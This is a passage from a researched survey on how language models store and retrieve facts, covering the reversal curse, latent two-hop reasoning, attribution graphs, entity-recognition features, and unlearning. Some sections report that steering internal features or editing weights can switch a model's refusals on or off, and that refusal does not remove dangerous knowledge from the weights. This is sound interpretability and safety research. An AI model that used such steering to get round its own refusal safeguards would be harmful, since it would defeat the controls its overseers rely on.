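Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the celebrity child of each of these parents, GPT-4 gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of them. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training had the same asymmetry.

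If the prompt states "A is B", models can infer "B is A", because both names are in the context and attention can connect them without relying on a fact stored in the weights. The failure to reverse learned facts therefore concerns what training stores in the weights rather than the ability to reverse a statement.

Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that the model predicts B better from A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this adjustment need not add information about A to the representation of B, because the sentence doesn't require the model to predict A from B. The one-directional effect of ROME edits fits this explanation.

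### Training that teaches the reverse

*Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a blank, does not show the reversal curse. This suggests that the training task matters, and researchers have since tried to change it for left-to-right models. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in normal order and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. The reversed copy of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would be "Paris in is The Eiffel Tower". The models became much better at recalling facts in reverse. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more data alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and even the whole internet states many of them in only one order.

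Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether such methods give a model one representation of a fact that works in both directions. They compared ordinary next-token training with two alternatives. In one, a model like BERT fills in blanks. In the other, a left-to-right model first sees the sentence with blanks and then produces the full sentence. The table shows how often the models answered the reverse question when training had stated the fact in only one order.

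| Test set | Next-token training | Filling in blanks | Blanked copy, then full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic facts | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The last two rows compare different models (BERT-Large for the blanks and Gemma-3 4B for the other methods), so the gaps between columns aren't due to the training method alone. In a further test, the researchers never blanked out the first entity, so the model never had to predict A from B, and accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. The methods seem to work because they train the model to make that prediction.

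The activations in the MLP layers also suggested that the models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. The activations for the two were far apart, and in the left-to-right model a linear classifier could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one. The two could still be connected non-linearly.

So models trained by next-token prediction still show the reversal curse in 2026, at least for facts they have seen in only one order. For famous facts, training data that contains both orders can hide it. Coda-Forno and colleagues list masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, which also learn from text on both sides, among the approaches that can reduce it.

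### Looking for the intermediate step

Researchers call a two-step answer latent if the model gives it without first writing out the intermediate step. The unnamed entity that connects the two steps is called the bridge entity. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the bridge, because the song and the mother's name might occur together in the training text. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using 45,595 prompts and three sizes of LLaMA-2. For the first step, they changed the song in the prompt from another one, such as "Thriller", to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether "Stevie" became more prominent at the end of the title.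 It did in up to 71% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% by chance.

For the second step, they strengthened the internal signal for Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. But if the first test succeeded 70% of the time and the second 60%, independently of each other, both would succeed 42% of the time, so the joint figure adds little to the separate results. Results also varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the types, the evidence for both steps appeared in more than 80% of cases.

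Larger models did better on the first step but hardly any better on the second. This may be because too few suitable layers are left for the second lookup, but Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

### Back-patching and lookups that come too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late*, with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They first removed prompts that a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of", since it might answer these correctly without identifying John Lennon. To read an internal vector, they inserted it into a separate prompt that made the model describe the entity the vector represented. This method, Patchscopes, can reveal a full name where the logit lens shows only one token.

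In correctly answered prompts, the bridge entity became readable at "Imagine" in the lower layers, and the answer at the last word in later layers. The layer numbers below are averages over the cases where the method could read the entity. The last column covers prompts that the model answered incorrectly although it could recall each fact separately.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity readable | Answer readable | Failures corrected by back-patching the last word |
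|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |

Back-patching takes a vector from a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer of the same prompt, and reruns the computation from there. If the second lookup failed because the bridge entity appeared too late, the vector can now pass through the layers that hold the second fact. Across six models and two positions, back-patching could correct between 32% and 66% of the failures.

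These figures are generous because a failure counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations, and some could work by chance. Testing the same number of arbitrary patches would show how often that happens. The timing also gives only modest support. In failed prompts, the bridge entity became readable 0.2 to 3 layers later in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two.

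The deeper layers also contain facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* describes alternative retrieval paths that run deeper than the main ones. A second lookup could use one of these paths, but a bridge entity that appears only near the last layers would still come too late.

### When the bridge entity becomes the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a second reason for failure. They tested Llama2-7B on 568 prompts about people that used a different word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model gave the correct answer (here "Leopold") for 52.3% of the prompts, the bridge entity ("Maria") for 42.4%, and an answer that skipped the first step ("Constanze", Mozart's own spouse) for the remaining 5.3%.

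The computation at "mother" can't depend on the word "spouse", which comes later, so the upper layers at that position prepare the same answer as in "Mozart's mother is", namely "Maria". When attention copies this information to the last word at layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 remain to find Maria's spouse. These layers raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" even more. The failure is therefore partly due to the late second lookup and partly due to the bridge entity, Maria, competing directly with the right answer.

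Yu and colleagues then added a component called back attention. After a normal run, it lets an early layer read vectors from higher layers, and the network runs again with this information added, so the modified model no longer answers in a single pass. In the Mozart example, layer 6 at the last word learned to read layers 27 to 30 at "mother". On a two-step test set, back attention raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 11.5% to 47.8%. The accuracy of three other models rose from between 6.5% and 8.8% to between 37.0% and 42.7%. Yu and colleagues compared the trained component with unmodified models, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

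### Why upper layers may not learn the second lookup

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied how this limitation arises in training. They taught an eight-layer transformer a set of invented facts and used some of them in two-step training questions. The model could later answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in one of those training questions, whether or not the first fact had. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model knew both facts.

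The reason seems to be that the upper layers don't need to look anything up to recall a single fact. The lower layers have found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map could replace everything after layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but fitted much less well for two-step questions. The researchers then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the same weights handled both lookups. This looped model succeeded on all types of two-step question.

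Reusing layers is not always enough, however. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, November 2026) tested models on questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in any two-step training example. An ordinary transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen therefore designed three looped variants that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the form in which names enter the network. Two of the three answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. But when they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell. The second step deteriorated while the model could still recall both facts.

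Larger language models also have trouble chaining newly learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts in a single pass, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training. Facts from the original training may be available in more layers, or in a form easier to chain, but the result alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

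### One pass or written steps

When a model writes down the bridge entity, depth no longer limits the second lookup, because the name "Stevie Wonder" enters the network as new input and the lookup can use every layer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, found that writing out the steps also strengthened recall of the individual facts, and that models often took shortcuts when they didn't write them out. Their measure relies on knowledge neurons, which don't reliably show where a fact is stored, but the difference in recall doesn't depend on locating the fact.

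Written steps probably help less with reversed facts. To answer who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, a model could write down "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and reverse it in the context, but it would first have to recall Tom Cruise's name.

More recent models are considerably better at answering in one pass. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The questions combine facts unlikely to occur together, and guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

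| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is less certain because its hidden reasoning can't be switched off. The researcher used a workaround and counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but may have missed some hidden reasoning.

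The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also come from prompts with filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Filler may help because it gives the model more positions at which to attempt the lookups in parallel. It can't extend the chain of layers, because a later position can read the output of layer 20, for example, only from layer 21 upwards.

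In open experiments, scale alone has improved two-step recall more slowly. In November 2026, Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* reported how models trained on general text answered two-step questions about birth years. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version. On the two-step version, only transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50%, and most other models scored close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage, so part of the difficulty may be finding the relevant information in a longer prompt.

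### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Patchscopes and the logit lens can show that a bridge entity is present, but not which components produced it or what the model did with it next. To follow a chain, researchers need units that correspond to concepts such as "Texas" and a way to measure the connections between them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. A common version is:

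features: f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec · f

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to describe each vector with few features. The autoencoder can have many more features than x has dimensions, so it suits vectors in superposition. But a sparse autoencoder describes a vector without explaining how an MLP layer turned "Dallas" into "Texas".

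A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output. It can therefore replace the layer, using a few readable features instead of thousands of neurons. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

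Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and in all later layers:

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ sum over layers m ≤ ℓ of W_dec(m → ℓ) · features(m)

If several MLP layers in a row strengthen the same idea, a single feature can represent their combined effect, whereas separate transcoders would need one feature per layer. This makes the resulting circuits much shorter.

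### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder. The replacement isn't exact, so they add an error term wherever its output differs from that of the original layers. They also fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. On this prompt, the replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original model.

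With those values fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × connection weight from s to t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes "Austin". Its influence is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If "Dallas" contributes 0.3 directly and a feature for capitals contributes 0.5, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 1.6. The full graph can have millions of such connections, so the researchers remove the weak ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the influence on the answer.

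### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas and capital features then both activate features that promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to "Austin", without going through Texas.

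The researchers checked the graph by changing features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then tested the intermediate step. They identified the features for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced another state's capital. The result is good evidence that the model can look up a capital from a state it has inferred.

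The swap doesn't show how much the Texas route contributes in a normal run. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation, which is a stronger intervention than removing them. A strong enough signal for California could outweigh the shortcut even if the shortcut normally contributed more to the answer. For some replacements that were not US states, the researchers needed even stronger signals.

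### What the graphs leave out

The replacement model only partly reproduces the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best cross-layer transcoder, run without corrections, predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The original model had completed these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate the figure. Adding error terms makes the outputs match on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms, and an exact match doesn't guarantee that the replacement reaches the output in the same way.

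A graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the last word but not why an attention head attended to Dallas. This omission is serious for factual recall, because the relation may help to select an attribute through those weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a method that explains attention weights through pairs of interacting features and adds these explanations to the graphs.

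Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas example therefore shows that two-step recall can happen inside a model, but not how often it does. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe open software that produces such graphs for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and other models, so other groups can look for more cases.

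*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) also questions whether cross-layer transcoders show the right number of steps. The researchers built a small logical model whose true circuit they knew. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. This is possible because the transcoder's features write to all later layers, and the penalty on active features encourages it because leaving out an intermediate feature lowers the loss. The researchers found early signs of the same problem in real language models, where cross-layer transcoders and separate transcoders for each layer sometimes gave sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

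This distortion removes intermediate steps rather than adding them, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step, which the swap in the real model also supports. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain. It could be a memorised link in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or a two-step computation that the transcoder has compressed into one. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* found similar shortcuts, where one node influences another both directly and through a third, more often than expected in all 99 graphs. Some of those direct connections may also come from the transcoder.

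## When the model does not know the fact or the prompt contradicts it

Most tracing experiments keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This makes sense for studying recall, but it excludes cases where the model must produce a next word without knowing the fact, or where the prompt contradicts it. It can also hide any component that determines whether the model answers at all, because patching between two prompts misses components that work the same way in both.

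### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, compared the two cases directly. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the entities in between. Using sparse autoencoders, they then scored every feature at the last token of the name:

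unknown score = share of unknown entities that activate the feature − share of known entities that activate it

A feature active on 80% of the unknown entities and 5% of the known ones would score 0.75 for unknown entities. The score for known entities reverses the subtraction. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and some worked for all four types of entity. The top unknown feature was active on the made-up name "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown features were active more often and the known features less often.

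The features also affect whether the model answers. The developers of Gemma 2 trained its chat version to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown entities and added a multiple of one feature's direction to the residual stream. With the unknown feature, refusals rose to almost 100% for every type of entity. With the known feature, they fell slightly, and the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, so the experiment shows that these directions can affect refusals, but not that they normally do. The researchers got better evidence by altering the weights so that no component could write to the unknown direction, which made refusals much rarer. The 9-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar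 but weaker effects.

The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so fine-tuning seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal. In the smaller Gemma, that signal also affects recall. The heads that extract attributes attend more to the last token of a known name than to that of an unknown one. Ferrando and colleagues lowered this attention, even for famous entities, by adding the unknown feature, and raised it by adding the known feature. So the vector at the end of a name holds attributes and also influences how strongly later heads read from it, probably through the keys those heads compute.

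The additive account of Chughtai and colleagues suggests one way a model could invent an answer. If the heads read little from the name, the components that respond to "plays the sport of" still raise the scores of many sports, and the most common one may score highest. The model would then name a sport, but its choice would have nothing to do with the person.

The signal has little effect when someone asks the model directly about its knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given entity, Gemma leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly. A different feature, in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, partly predicts errors on the questions that the model does answer. It responds to text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the feature's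 activation just before the answer identifies the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Refusal as the default in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default makes the model say it has too little information to answer. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities inhibit this circuit and the model answers "basketball". The model doesn't know the name Michael Batkin, so the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

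The default applies to conversations. When the same model is given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with "pickleball", as expected from training that always rewards a plausible next word.

In Gemma, a signal for unknown names seems to cause refusals, whereas in Claude a signal for known names prevents them. The two findings may describe the same mechanism. Claude also has features for unfamiliar names, which appear to be active for any name until the known-entity features suppress them. The separation score would select these features because they would be active on unknown entities and silent on known ones. The score doesn't show whether a feature detects unknown names or is active by default and suppressed by known ones.

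A model can invent an answer when its known-entity signal turns on by mistake. Anthropic reports that this can happen when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The signal then switches off the refusal, and the model produces an answer anyway. For example, when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse.

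This explains why a model might answer a question it should decline, but the circuit is incomplete. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan, so other components must help suppress the refusal.

### Recall quality, model size and frequency

Recognising a name is separate from recalling the details. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured recall of details by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked the title, authors, year and other details against catalogues. They multiplied accuracy by relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1. They used the number of works about each topic in the OpenAlex catalogue as a proxy for how often the topic appears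 in training data. The counts ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas.

For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0 and 1:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Putting three model sizes into the formula gives these predictions:

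| Parameters | Climate change | School dropout in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. Results on rare topics therefore improve slowly. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on the rural dropout topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far outside the range of model sizes used to fit the formula.

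The fit has an R² of 0.599, so size and frequency together account for about 60% of the variation. Size alone accounts for 42%. Smith and colleagues also checked whether each of the 38 models did better on more frequent topics, and 37 did, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. They used this check rather than refitting the curve to all the models, some of which have undisclosed sizes.

The errors also changed with model size. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different publication years. Qwen3 8B gave "Smith" as a first author for all 24 topics. Larger models more often named a real paper and got some of its details wrong. They also recalled less-cited work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

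Smith and colleagues explain the curve through superposition. Repetition in the training data strengthens a stored item's signal, while overlap with other items produces noise, which falls as the model gets larger. The model recalls an item if its signal exceeds the noise. On this account, items interfere across the whole network as they do in a linear memory. This would explain why a model can recognise a researcher's name, which it has seen often, but not recall the titles of that person's papers. However, the study did not examine activations. A straight line in the two logarithms fitted almost as well as the sigmoid, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for the explanation.

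Some of the remaining 40% comes from differences in training, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. The number of works is also an ambiguous measure, because a topic with more papers offers more repetition but also more separate facts to store. The results cover only references in English.

The study provides almost no evidence about refusals, because the prompt demanded a list of ten references and forbade any commentary. In 912 combinations of model and topic, only one model refused, once. So the scaling result describes how well a model recalls when it has to answer, while the entity features help determine whether it answers, and a model could improve in one of these respects without improving in the other.

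### When the prompt says Rome

Suppose a text states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is. "Rome" would be a grounded answer and "Paris" an ungrounded one. Monea and colleagues avoid the word "hallucination" here because its meaning is unsettled. One common definition covers any output that contradicts the source text, so "Paris" would be a hallucination despite being true. It helps to separate such cases from those where a model invents a sport for a person it does not know, because a model that answers "Paris" has recalled a fact. The open question is why it gave that fact instead of the answer in the text.

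In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in", "Rome" comes after the first "Tower", so it cannot affect the vector there. Any attributes that the early layers add to that vector are therefore the usual ones, including Paris. The last position can then draw on both that vector and the word "Rome".

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied this conflict with 248 countries and territories. For example, they told the model that the capital of Poland was London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. Pairing every country with every wrong capital gave about 63,000 prompts. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it.

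The models gave the memorised capital more often for countries that were frequent in the training text. They were also less likely to adopt a city from the prompt if it was frequent, such as Beijing, than if it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. As model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the models relied more on memory, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones. Smith and colleagues found the same dependence on size and frequency for references, but here a stronger memory can make the model fail to follow its instructions.

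Yu and colleagues then calculated how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B directly favoured the memorised city over the one in the prompt. One head in layer 15 strongly favoured the memorised city. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution, so this result overstates its normal role. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough to promote the memorised answer, because MLP layers hold much of the stored knowledge.

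The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, which suggests that it deals with places rather than memory in general. On CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the same intervention reduced both memorised and prompted answers and increased the number of invalid ones.

### Heads that suppress copying

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found a different kind of attention head that favors the remembered fact over the one in the prompt. They gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model copied the false answer in 96% of cases. Two heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of attention's total contribution against the copied word.

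These heads attended to "Google" and lowered its score, although one would expect them to read "Apple" from the subject. Suppose, for illustration, that "Google" has a logit of 17 and "Apple" has a logit of 15. A head that subtracts 3 from the logit of "Google" makes the model answer "Apple" without raising the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by 5, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

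A head that suppresses "Google" might do so because the statement is false or because the answer would repeat the prompt. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested which by putting the true answer into the first sentence. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy. But at ten times the normal attention, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads suppress copying in general, so they favour the true answer only when the text to be copied is false.

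Campregher and colleagues also found that 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the answer in the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". This greatly changes the result of strengthening the heads:

| GPT-2 small, attention multiplied by 10 | True answers |
|---|---|
| Answer appears in the subject's name | 71% |
| Answer does not appear there | 23% |

Much of the apparent gain in recall was therefore probably copying from a different place. In Pythia 6.9B, where fewer prompts had this flaw, the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40% on the prompts without the hint.

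The flaw also weakens a result that seemed to confirm subject enrichment. Ortu and colleagues found that the first MLP layer strongly raises the true answer's logit at the subject. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, show that this signal is weak in GPT-2 small for topics such as arts and entertainment, where the subject's name seldom contains the answer. The word "Microsoft" in a product's name is enough to produce the signal. The other evidence for enrichment doesn't depend on these prompts.

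### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that the models could complete, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After Dotsinski and colleagues corrected the selection, the main results still held in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

These findings held much less well in Llama 3.1 8B. Recalled and copied answers still competed in its upper layers, but only one head clearly favoured the copied answer, while many heads each contributed a little to the true one. Switching off the head that favoured copying, or strengthening the two most important heads for the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether Llama distributes the computation over more heads or the method, which reads each head through the unembedding, misses important ones.

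The important heads also vary with the topic. In Pythia 6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head in layer 24 that supports the copied answer for locations and the stored answer for languages. Its average effect is close to zero, so it would not stand out in a study of the whole dataset.

Rewording the prompt can have as large an effect as strengthening the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer in about 50% of cases, compared with 5% for the repeated sentence, though the two sets of prompts were not identical. Repeating a sentence almost word for word makes the model more likely to repeat its ending, so the original prompts partly measured how strongly a model continues a pattern.

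All of these experiments on contradictory prompts used base models. Fine-tuning teaches chat models to treat a user's text differently from their own, and Dotsinski and colleagues are wary of extending their conclusions to such models. The evidence on unknown entities does cover chat models, because the features that Ferrando and colleagues found in base models also controlled refusals in the chat versions.

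## Removing knowledge from a model's weights

A chat model that refuses to answer a question may still have the answer stored in its weights, because the signals that trigger a refusal don't delete anything from them. If that knowledge could help someone build a weapon, safety depends on the model refusing every time. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, therefore distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will provide it. A model without the knowledge can't supply it from memory, however someone words the request.

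Unlearning is the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Researchers define a forget set of facts to remove and a retain set of facts to keep. Retraining the model without the unwanted text would be simpler, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues consider it too expensive for current models (*LACUNA*, 2026). Research on recall suggests a cheaper option, because if MLP layers retrieve a fact at the last token of the subject's name, changing only those layers might be enough.

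### Suppressing, blocking and erasing

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. One option is to train the last layers to lower the logit of "Paris" after a prompt asking where the tower is. This suppresses the answer, but the vector at "Tower" still contains the city, so a question in another format may bring it out.

Another option is to block extraction by changing the attention heads that copy the city from "Tower" to "in". The city may then disappear from the last position, but a classifier could still read it at "Tower", and other heads may still be able to copy it to the last position.

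To erase the association, the developer has to change what the MLP layers return for the tower. In the two-landmark memory used earlier, the matrix was [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]]. Applying ROME's formula with a target of zero for the tower gives:

Ŵ = [[0, 0], [0, 1.25]]

The tower's key (1, 0) now returns (0, 0), while the Colosseum's key (0.6, 0.8) still returns Rome, (0, 1). This matrix no longer holds the tower's location. A real model has many such matrices, and the alternative retrieval paths in Llama and Qwen suggest that erasing a fact in one layer often leaves the model another way to retrieve it.

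All three changes can pass a test that repeats the original question. To distinguish them, researchers have to ask the question in other formats, read the model's internal vectors, or check how easily the model relearns the fact.

### Targeting the lookup layers

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used all three checks on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and compared several ways of choosing which components to train. Output tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, using causal tracing or a faster approximation called attribution patching. Fact lookup selects the MLP layers that enrich the subject's representation. To find these layers for athletes and their sports, the researchers trained a classifier on each layer's activations and chose the layers where its accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other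 two models. For facts from CounterFact, they used path patching to find the MLP layers that feed the components extracting the fact.

Causal tracing is grouped here with the methods that favour the output because it gave the highest scores to later MLP layers in Gemma-7B, even though Meng and colleagues used it to find the MLP layers at the subject.

The training then changed only the chosen components, to reduce this loss:

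loss = λ₁ × forget loss + λ₂ × loss on retained facts + λ₃ × loss on general text

The forget loss grows with the probability of the correct sport, and the λ values set the balance between the three aims. In one task, the models were trained to forget the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns below show how often they still gave the right sport, so lower is better. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, used here to check for side effects.

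| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Retained facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

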